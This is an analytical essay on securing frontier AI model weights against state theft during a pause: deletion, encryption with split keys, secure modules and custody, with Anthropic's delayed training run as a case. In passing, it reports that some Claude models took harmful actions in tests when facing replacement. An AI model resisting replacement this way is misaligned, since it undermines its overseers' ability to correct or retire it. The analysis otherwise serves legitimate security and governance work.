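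A longer pause demands better security. To keep the expected harm from theft at 1.5 percent over a ten-year worldwide halt, developers would need defences that defeated a top-priority operation about 99.7 percent of the time in any two-year period. The chance of a theft would have to be about one-thirtieth of what the stricter end of the commenter's test allows.

A frozen model could become more valuable to a thief even if all training stopped. Greenblatt warns in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that a stolen model could become more dangerous as people improve elicitation, the techniques for getting better work out of an existing model. With better prompts, better software tools and cheaper chips, a thief could do more with the same weights in year nine of a pause than in year one.

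During a pause, defenders can make a model's hacking ability less valuable by repairing software flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Published repairs can also help attackers, at least briefly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update. A long pause would give users more time to install repairs, but it would do less against a model whose main danger lay elsewhere, such as in its skill at AI research.

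A worldwide halt would also slow the improvement of attackers' AI tools, since nobody would be training better ones. If only one developer pauses, those tools keep improving, so attackers become more capable of stealing the frozen model, but they have less reason to steal it because it loses value.

If a halt covered only American developers, Chinese developers would eventually catch up, and the harm from theft would then level off. Catching up might take longer than the historical lag of seven months, because they would have no new American models to distil or learn from. It might take much longer if the halt came just after an unusually large advance. AISI cautions that its estimates don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

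A longer halt may also raise the theft rate by leading thieves to spend more on each attempt. A state that expects to match a model in seven months can save at most seven months by stealing it. If the state expects a worldwide halt to last ten years, a theft at the start could give it exclusive use of the model for about 17 times as long, which would justify a much larger operation. The commenter who proposed the two-year test thought developers might need protection against an "unprecedentedly high effort attack" soon after they reached SL5.

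## Pausing before or after the dangerous model is trained

A developer can avoid years of guarding a dangerous model by not training it, or by delaying training until it can protect the model. Anthropic chose to wait in late 2026. The delay its spokesperson mentioned to Mills affected pretraining, the first main phase of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

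### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay when it filed for its initial public offering (IPO) in October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to strengthen protections against theft of its weights and intellectual property.

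In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that these models required better security and alignment than Anthropic then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, treats this delay as the same one described in the filing, which fits the dates, since Anthropic filed on 26 October.

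Anthropic had postponed a training run it had not yet started, although headlines called this a pause in training. It therefore had no partly trained version of the new model to guard.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, so other developers presumably have many flaws too, fixed or not. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes his promise to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with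 its progress by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later phases of training anyway. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and this persuaded even Tech Trenches that Anthropic had moved something. Evaluators with an employee's access could compare the company's plans with what its clusters were doing, and Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in.

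### What six weeks can buy

The delay protects only the model that Anthropic has yet to train. A thief could still take Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which the company announced on 9 November, or the stronger unreleased models that Mills described.

How much the delay protects the next model depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance per year of stealing the model before Anthropic finishes its security work and a 5 percent chance per year afterward, and that the model stops being worth stealing a year after training was originally due to start, because rivals have caught up. If Anthropic had started training on time and finished the security work six weeks into the run, the chance of a theft would be about 5.6 percent. Waiting six weeks to start reduces that to about 4.4 percent.

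Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, since a model six weeks into pretraining may not be worth much. But if Anthropic would never have finished the security work during a training run, the comparison is between 10 percent and 4.4 percent. A company may also struggle to move a run to a more secure cluster once it has begun. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ensuring that the security work gets done, rather than from the six weeks in which the weights do not exist.

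Pausing uses up part of Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

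Pausing before training has another advantage, which is harder to quantify. A developer that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will find it painful to lock away, and its staff and investors will press for some use of it. The developer would face less of this pressure if it had not built the model.

### Approval before training

Anthropic set its own standard and will judge whether it has met it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI in the United States, would give that judgement to a government agency. It borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can produce and sell the aircraft.

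A developer would first tell the agency how much computing power it planned to use. Any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would need a Training Authorization. To get one, the developer would describe the model, give a timeline and estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training. The agency would also verify that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the agency would monitor the run and draw up requirements for release, while the developer planned experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer would carry out these experiments on the finished model.

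Theft is a main reason for starting so early. *Certified Safe* describes its most worrying possibility as a foreign state stealing a highly capable model from an American company, and points out that a thief can take a model that nobody has used yet. An agency that waited until just before release to step in could be too late.

Drug regulators can sometimes recover a dangerous product after its release. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. *Certified Safe* proposes giving an AI regulator the power to recall models too. But no regulator could count on recovering every copy of stolen weights, so AI needs checks at an earlier stage than drugs do.

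*Certified Safe* would accept a system that at first required approval only before release, and later also before training, once models became more obvious targets. That condition has arguably been met since April 2026, when Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

A threshold based on computing power will miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites a 7-billion-weight model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion weights. A developer could also lie about the size of a training run, although spending on that scale is hard to hide. The agency would become a target too, because it would hold descriptions of every leading model before anyone had trained it. *Certified Safe* recommends strict security for the agency's staff and files, and notes that thieves do not regularly steal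 the aircraft designs that manufacturers give the FAA.

The hardest choice is how much security to require. If the agency required only the security developers can already provide, a capable state might still steal the model. If it required SL5, the approval process could amount to a long pause, since RAND estimates that developers might need five years to reach that level.

### Breakout time

Another proposal would stop development while a thief would still need years to build a dangerous model, meaning one that could improve itself without humans or help someone carry out a biological attack. It borrows the idea of "breakout time" from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

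A limit just below the dangerous level would not leave enough time. Better models speed up research on their successors, so developers would probably cover the last fifth of the distance faster than the fifth before it. A thief who copied a model 80 percent of the way to the dangerous level might reach it before anyone noticed.

Under the proposal, breakout time should therefore be at least two to three years. Estimates of AI progress could be badly wrong, and governments may need a full year to react. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a secret project. Their chance of noticing it before it finished would be about 98 percent if it took three years, 72 percent if it took one year and only 34 percent if it took four months. A government that aims for three years and gets one is therefore much better off than a government that aims for one year and gets four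 months.

Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by restricting chips as well as models. The older the model they allowed, the more chips they could let each company have. But restricting chips may help less than it seems to. Suppose the leader would need a year at full speed to reach the dangerous level, and a thief has the leader's model but only a quarter of the leader's chips. If progress depended only on chips, the thief would need four years. If half of that progress came from better algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes, and the thief's researchers were as good at finding them as the leader's, the thief would need only about 19 months.

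The comparison with Iran is weaker in other ways. Iran had no bomb when it signed the deal, and enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more uranium. AI developers already have powerful models and large stocks of chips, and they use both to build the next model. If self-improving AI is only a year or two away at the current pace, today's best models already fail the test. Governments would then have to take away many of the developers' chips or have them delete some finished models.

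Deleting models would gain limited time, because a would-be thief could start from the best model that anyone can download. If open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, deleting every closed model would delay him by roughly the time he needs to make up those four months of progress. Limits on chips and research would have to provide the rest of a two-year breakout time.

Chips may be easier to control than uranium equipment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 machines a year for $200 million to $400 million each, which makes a secret purchase difficult. The chips that companies already own are the larger problem.

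A breakout limit makes theft less harmful, though not less likely. Thieves get a model that is not yet dangerous and have to build the dangerous one while inspectors are looking for them.

### Reasons to train the model first

Rules that apply before training depend on predicting what a model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities can appear in sudden jumps. Some researchers think these jumps are partly an illusion caused by how tests score models, but developers can still be surprised because they test only occasionally and their tests have gaps. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic shocked researchers.

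Poor forecasts lead regulators to block harmless models and allow dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the next 100 large training runs would produce a dangerous model, and a forecast flags 80 percent of those runs and 30 percent of the others. A regulator that blocked every flagged run would stop 16 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones, and would let four dangerous ones through. Developers could improve the forecasts by experimenting on smaller models, but those models might not show a sudden jump in capabilities.

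A trained model may also help to make itself and its successors safe. A developer with a lead of up to a year might therefore do best to continue until its models are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then use most of its lead to pause there. A six-month pause would produce 18 months' worth of safety research if such a model tripled the pace, but only about seven months' worth if the developer paused with an earlier model that raised the pace by a fifth. The developer might have reason to pause sooner, for example if it could no longer control its models or if its lead was long enough for two pauses.

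Security work benefits too, but it may not need the next model. Anthropic is using existing versions of Claude to write replacements for outside software, and a developer that has stopped training can continue this kind of work.

Waiting to pause also brings the developer closer to building the model that a thief would most want. *Certified Safe* and the breakout proposal both aim to keep the developer from reaching that point with weak security.

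When security is weak, developers can even lose little by slowing down early, because their rivals would have copied whatever they built by going faster. Suppose Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models and methods, and would move at a third of the American pace without them. If all the American developers slowed to that pace, they could spread one year of progress over three without falling behind, and would gain two years for safety work.

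This works only if American developers act together and know how fast their rivals would advance on their own. If they underestimated that pace, they would fall behind. It also becomes less worthwhile as security improves, because a developer that can keep its discoveries secret has a real lead to lose.

The disagreement over when to stop is partly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely if they slow down. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about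 an agreement. He thinks developers will need many years to make the risk very small, even with AI systems helping them. If he is right, a few extra months of progress before the pause would not make up for the danger of going further.

### What an early stop leaves behind

A developer that stops before training still has its older models, code, research results and chips. A thief can take all of these except the chips. Someone who stole the code and the plans for a run, and had enough chips, could train the model even while the developer waited. They would gain much less than from stealing the weights, because they would have to pay for the training and might get it wrong.

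The developer can also restart quickly. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, so it will probably keep receiving chips even if it pauses training. If a run would take 90 days today and the developer doubled its usable chips during a year-long pause, the same run might take 45 days afterwards.

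A fast restart helps if a rival turns out to be cheating, but it also makes an agreement fragile, because each side knows the other could have the forbidden model within a few months. A worldwide pause that left everyone with full data centres and finished plans would allow a breakout time, and therefore a warning, of only those few months.

| Where the developer stops | What a thief can steal | What the developer learns about the new model | How soon work can resume |
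|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Older models, code and plans | Only forecasts and results from smaller models | After a full run, which takes weeks or months |
| Partway through | Also partly trained weights | How its abilities have grown so far | After the rest of the run |
| After training, before staff use it | The finished weights | Test results from the model itself | Almost at once |
| After staff begin using it | The finished weights, with more people and programs near them | How it behaves in real work | Work has not stopped |

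Stopping partway through training lets the developer learn something without finishing a dangerous model. *Certified Safe* recommends testing checkpoints, the versions saved during training, to see whether abilities are growing as predicted. But a thief who steals a checkpoint has less work left to do if the run was close to its end.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after finishing a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making its successor more capable. Staff can still use it for security and safety research if they have confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

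A waiting period after training gives researchers time to study a model before its developer uses it to speed up work on the next one, but a thief would not have to wait. Someone who stole the model on the first day of a 90-day wait, and had the chips to run it, could use it for their own research almost three months before the developer did. The waiting period therefore works best when strong security is in place before training ends.

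### Rules that tie training to security

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and required some preparation before training. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to set out the abilities that would define ASL-4, and tests for early signs of them, before training any ASL-3 model.

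Later versions loosened the promise. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy gave general thresholds for ASL-4 but left out the detailed tests for warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and told Obsolete that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures.

NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that, under a March 2025 update, Anthropic would add security protections before rolling out a model if testing showed that it might help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. A rule tied to rollout can leave a finished model with weaker protection while staff test and use it. Anthropic's staff, for example, were already using Mythos Preview when the company-wide security effort began.

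Anthropic applied the condition before training by delaying its next run. That is a stronger rule against theft, but Amodei describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. OpenAI imposed a security condition on training in August 2026, when it held back Astra work that did not meet its new requirements, but it already had a version of Astra to protect. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills about newer safety requirements that could slow the release of models, but she does not report whether they also apply before training.

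Amodei wants Congress to go further and require developers to assess security risks before they begin training a new frontier model. Officials could block the training of a model that reached a certain level of ability without security to match, as Mynavi News explains. Before anyone could test a model, they would have to decide how much security it needed, which is the same forecasting problem the agency faces in *Certified Safe*.

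Anthropic had been promoting a much narrower power a few weeks earlier. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico on 16 October, that would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Weak security would rarely meet that test before training, because the model would at least have to be trained and then stolen before any disaster could happen.

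## Deleting, locking or placing the weights in custody

A developer that has trained a dangerous model has weights to protect even if nobody ever runs them. It can delete them, encrypt them and store them offline, or place them in custody so that no party can use or copy them alone. Anthropic once promised to delete weights it could not secure, and later promised to preserve the weights of many of its models.

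### A promise to delete, then a promise to keep

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would immediately lock down access to a model's weights if the model became more dangerous during training than the company had prepared for. Its chief executive, head of security and others would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a firmer promise about models that needed ASL-3 protection before the company could provide it. Anthropic would first look for an equally strong interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If that failed, it wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to need such steps rarely.

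The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process weights. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or insiders who had that access or could request it. Anthropic could therefore have met the standard and kept a model without breaking its promise, even if it expected a determined intelligence service to steal the model.

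Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), contains no deletion clause. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in certain situations, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A delay would leave the weights where they are. Anthropic remains free to take stronger measures, including deleting a model.

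Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's rewrite dropped its commitment to pause partly because the company feared falling behind less careful rivals. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that could trigger expensive measures or a pause. A deletion clause creates the same incentive, because a company that judges its own security can keep its model by finding that security adequate. The rewrite also moved protection at RAND's SL4 from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

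Anthropic had meanwhile promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and every later model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety, because in tests some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to resist it. Anthropic also wants to study old models, and it thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons.

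Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The process includes interviewing the model about its retirement. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again.

For almost four months, until version 3 replaced the deletion clause, Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve weights could have conflicted over a model that staff used widely but the company could not secure. Staff began using Mythos Preview on the day version 3 took effect. The preservation promise apparently covers that model, so Anthropic has to guard its weights indefinitely.

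Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not cover a model that it trains and shelves before putting it to significant use. The promise also doesn't require the company to keep weights online, so it could store encrypted copies in a vault. However, if Anthropic failed or another firm bought it, the new owners might want to sell the archive.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the data is, so a developer has to overwrite the data or destroy the drives. It also has to find every copy, including any backups, checkpoints saved during training, and compressed or modified versions that researchers made. If there are 20 copies and the developer has an independent 1 percent chance of overlooking each, the chance that at least one survives is about 18 percent.

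Deleting the weights does not remove stolen copies. If a state has already stolen the model unnoticed, deletion leaves that state with the only copy, and the developer can no longer use the model to look for weaknesses the thief might exploit. Deletion therefore protects best soon after training, before anyone has had much time to steal the weights.

Proving deletion to outsiders is harder still. Inspectors can watch a developer shred drives, but they can't rule out that another copy exists. Encryption makes this somewhat easier. If the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including any stolen ones. Inspectors then have to account for one small key instead of terabytes of data on many drives. But a small key is easy to copy secretly, so a suspicious government would probably assume that the developer could still recover the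 model.

The developer may also be able to train the model again. If the original run took 90 days and the developer still has its code, data and chips, it could replace the deleted model in about 90 days. Retraining will probably become cheaper. If the cost of reaching the same ability halved every year, a model that cost $200 million would cost $25 million to replace after three years. Destroying the code and data as well would make retraining harder, but the researchers would still remember their main ideas.

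Deletion is also less drastic because the developer can retrain the model. A developer with weak security could delete a model, improve its defences and repeat the run later. It would then be in much the same position as if it had waited to train, apart from the money spent. If retraining would cost $200 million and a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, deletion would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of theft by more than 2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out what the developer could have learned from the model in the meantime, which may be worth far more than the cost of training.

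### Encrypting the weights and dividing the key

Encryption at rest means encrypting stored files that nobody is using. A program generates a random key, typically 256 bits long (64 characters when written down), and uses it to scramble the weights into data that looks random. The developer checks that the key can reverse the process, stores the key separately and destroys the unscrambled weights. If the cipher is sound, a thief who has only the encrypted file would have to guess the key, and no foreseeable computer could try enough possibilities.

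The developer must now guard the key above all. The key is only 64 characters long, so an insider could photograph it, and limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. A single holder could sell or lose it. Giving five people full copies makes loss unlikely, but a thief then needs to get a copy from only one of them.

Secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key so that a chosen number of people must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the developer wants any three of five custodians to be able to recover it. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses all three to define a curve:

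y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The first custodian receives the value of y when x is 1, which is 12. The others receive the values when x is 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 21, 34, 51 and 72. The developer then destroys its own record of the key and the curve.

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type, and the key is the value of y when x is 0. The first three custodians can recover it by multiplying the first share by three, subtracting three times the second and adding the third:

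3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two custodians can't do this, because many curves pass through their two points and each gives a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. A thief with two shares then learns nothing about the key, however powerful the thief's computer.

Suppose each custodian has an independent 10 percent chance of compromise, through hacking, bribery or coercion. If one custodian held the whole key, a thief would have a 10 percent chance of getting it. Under the three-of-five scheme, the thief has to compromise three, four or all five custodians:

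10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9 percent

Custodians can also die, lose their shares or refuse to cooperate. The key is lost if at least three of them fail in this way. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the probability of losing the key is again about 0.9 percent. Changing the threshold lowers one risk and raises the other.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
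|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A thief also has to steal the encrypted file. If the chance of that were 20 percent, independent of the chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both under the three-of-five scheme would be about 0.2 percent.

Custodians may not be independent. They might use the same software, buy the same safes or answer to the same government. If there were a 2 percent chance that one shared weakness exposed every share, the thief's chance of getting the key would rise from 0.9 to about 2.8 percent. Choosing custodians who differ in their equipment, location and loyalties helps reduce this risk.

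The risk also grows over time if a thief can collect shares one by one. If each custodian has a 10 percent chance of compromise every year, the thief has a 77 percent chance of collecting three shares within ten years. Custodians can prevent this by changing their shares every year without changing the key. They add to each share the value of a new random curve that equals zero when x is 0. Old shares no longer work with new ones, so the thief has to get three in the same year. The ten-year risk then falls to about 8 percent if the custodians destroy their old shares.

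A similar arrangement already protects part of the internet. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, has divided the means of restoring an important signing key from backup among seven people around the world, any five of whom would be enough. For routine use of the key, ICANN holds a formal ceremony in a secure building, and it had to postpone one in February 2020 because a safe would not open.

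### When the lock stops protecting the model

Once the custodians combine their shares of the key to run the model, an attacker who controls the computer can copy the decrypted weights without obtaining any of the shares. The attacker keeps that copy even if the custodians lock the model again.

Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in an isolated part of a chip, with its memory encrypted. Outsiders can also use the hardware to verify which program is running. *AI Security Priorities* notes that current work focuses on running finished models, although training also needs protection. Even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may be able to reach the weights.

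If a developer unlocks a shelved model for one week of testing every quarter, the weights are exposed for about 8 percent of the year. But the risk of theft might fall by much less than 92 percent, because a spy who knew the schedule could prepare for months and act during one of those weeks.

Someone could also steal the encrypted file and wait for the cipher to fail. The developer could re-encrypt its own copies but not the stolen one. The discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 show that some widely used encryption may be weaker than people thought, although neither company has said that the ciphers used for stored files are affected. If the cipher had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a nearly 10 percent chance of failing within ten years. By then the model would probably be worthless, unless every developer had stopped training.

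Quantum computers are a smaller threat to the ciphers normally used for stored files than to RSA. But if the developer sends the shares over the internet using RSA, an eavesdropper can record them and perhaps decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. It would be safer for the custodians to collect their shares in person.

A developer could protect a shelved model without relying on a cipher by generating a random file as long as the weights, combining the two bit by bit, and storing the random file and the result in different places. Neither file would reveal anything without the other, even to a thief with unlimited computing power, as long as the random file was truly random and the developer never reused it. A two-terabyte model would need two terabytes of random data, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The method would be awkward for a model in daily use but practical for one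 that nobody runs.

### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a device that would keep the weights locked away even while the model runs. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. The module would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. Banks already guard encryption keys with similar hardware, but those devices are far simpler than a chip that can run a large AI model.

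The proposed chip would have no operating system and would perform only the operations needed to run a model. It would hold the weights in memory that the owner could write to only once. Inputs and intermediate results would go into a separate area, connected by fixed pathways that prevent the weights from crossing. An independent monitor would check that every operation was valid. If the module detected tampering, it could erase its secrets. Because the design is relatively simple, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work, which is impractical for ordinary processors.

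No such module exists yet. Companies working on tamper resistance against state attackers estimated that they would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and the complete module is probably several years away. A developer that pauses in 2027 therefore could not count on having one.

Distillation would still be possible, and preventing it is an unsolved problem for many uses. Limiting the module's output would help. If the module released one megabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 answers of 1,000 tokens, an attacker who found a way to hide the weights in the answers would need about 5,500 years to extract two terabytes of them. Collecting 151 million such answers, the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba, would take about 1,650 years.

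But 250 answers a day might be too few for serious research. If the module released a gigabyte a day instead, the weights could leak out in five and a half years, and the 151 million answers could leak out in about 20 months. The right limit therefore depends partly on how long the pause will last.

The module would also restrict safety research. Researchers could test how the model behaves, but many also want to examine its internal calculations or train it further, and a device that only answers questions prevents both. Engineers could add functions for such research, but each one would give an attacker another way to extract the weights.

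### Who would hold the keys

A secure module leaves open who controls the model, because somebody has to generate, hold and replace the keys. In current confidential computing systems, the hardware manufacturer does this by default. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement, because the choice of who manages the keys has important political consequences.

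The simplest arrangement keeps control of the weights inside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to require more than one person to approve access to weights, and to make that access temporary. This helps against a lone insider, but everyone involved works for the same employer, so a chief executive could order staff to unlock the model or replace those who refused.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recognises that danger and recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with their models. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. Giving some of the shares to outsiders would be one way to follow it.

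A government holding the weights could provide guards, secret intelligence about attackers and legal authority over the building. It could also use the model for spying or war, and foreign rivals would probably assume it was. An independent organisation with no products to sell would have less reason to misuse the model, but it might lack the money and experience to resist a foreign intelligence service.

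International custody would spread control further. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that secure weight modules could help countries verify each other's promises about how they use models. In one possible version, several governments would inspect a module before anyone loaded the weights, and each would then receive a share of the key. A shelved model doesn't need to run, so governments could use ordinary encryption and secret sharing now instead of waiting for the module.

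In a three-of-five scheme, any three custodians can open the model or keep it shut. If three of them live under one government, that government might be able to force them to hand over their shares. To prevent this, a developer could allow no more than two custodians in any one country. If the countries were rivals, their governments would be less likely to conspire, but they could also refuse to open the model in an emergency, such as an attack by a similar model.

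The United States made a comparable offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The Soviet Union objected partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A government might object similarly if it were asked to stop its own AI development while an American company deposited its best model, particularly if it suspected that the company had kept a copy.

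Naming custodians also lets spies know whom to recruit. Custody can greatly reduce the number of people who could leak the model on their own, but each custodian would need protection for as long as the model remained dangerous.

### The smallpox stocks

Governments have spent decades deciding whether to destroy the smallpox virus they hold in custody. In the 1970s, dozens of laboratories held samples. One was in Birmingham, England, where Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building, caught the disease and died in 1978. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a global vaccination campaign. Laboratories gradually destroyed or gave up their samples, and by 1984 the only declared stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

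WHO's advisers first proposed destroying both collections of smallpox virus by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, later chose June 1999, then postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and then allowed research to continue without a fixed end date. It discussed the question again in 2011 and 2014 but did not set a new date, and both collections still exist.

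The delays had some justification. Researchers used live virus to help develop two antiviral drugs, which American regulators approved in 2018 and 2021. Supporters of keeping the stocks also argued that the world needed better treatments because someone else might have secret samples. Critics replied that there would always be another experiment to do, and that every year of delay left open the possibility of an accident or theft. A developer would probably hear the same arguments about a shelved model, and would also face commercial pressure to keep it.

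Officials had also lost track of some samples. In 2014, American government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox, dating from around the 1950s. Two contained live virus, although the United States had supposedly kept all its smallpox in Atlanta for decades. Copying a model file is far easier than growing a virus, so a developer should expect to find stray copies of a model too.

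Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the programme had produced smallpox by the ton. If he was right, the Soviet government held one of the world's two official collections of the virus while secretly preparing to use it as a weapon. WHO teams inspect both sites, but checking that a laboratory stores its samples safely doesn't reveal what its government is doing elsewhere.

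Destroying the smallpox stocks would also achieve less now than it would have in 1993. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a University of Alberta team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-ordered pieces of DNA for about $100,000. A skilled group might be able to make smallpox in a similar way. Destroying the vials would remove one source of the virus but leave the instructions for making it, much as deleting a model's weights leaves the code and data for retraining it.

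The comparison with smallpox probably makes custody of AI models look easier than it would be. Inspectors can count vials of the virus and may notice that one is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Smallpox also has little commercial value, whereas a company might lose billions by leaving its best model in a vault.

### Choosing among the options

| Option | Risk of theft | Getting the model back | Use for safety research | Who gains power |
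|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None for deleted copies, but overlooked and stolen copies remain | Only by retraining | Only saved results | Nobody, unless a thief already has a copy |
| Encryption with one keyholder | 10% for the key in the example | Easy | None while locked | The keyholder |
| Encryption with a three-of-five key | 0.9% for the key in the example | Needs three custodians | None while locked | Any three custodians |
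| Secure weight module | Probably lower than on an ordinary server, but answers can leak | Easy while the module works | Tests of behaviour, with little study of the model's insides | Whoever controls the keys and sets the rules |

If nobody needs to run a model, encrypting it and dividing the key among custodians looks better than immediate deletion in most cases. This removes most of the risk and lets the developer change its mind. Deletion also remains possible, because in a three-of-five scheme any three custodians can make the model unreadable by destroying their shares. Immediate deletion is better if the developer can't find trustworthy custodians, or if it thinks a state is likely to obtain both the file and the key.

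A developer might also prefer deletion because it doesn't trust its future decisions. A new chief executive, a falling share price or a government in a crisis could lead to the model's release before it is safe. Custodians outside the company can resist some of that pressure, but the developer or a government may be able to persuade or compel them.

If safety researchers need the model, the developer could keep it in use on an isolated system and lock it when they finish. The smallpox research suggests that they may never agree that they have finished. Setting a deadline may not help much, since governments repeatedly postponed the deadlines for destroying the smallpox virus stocks.

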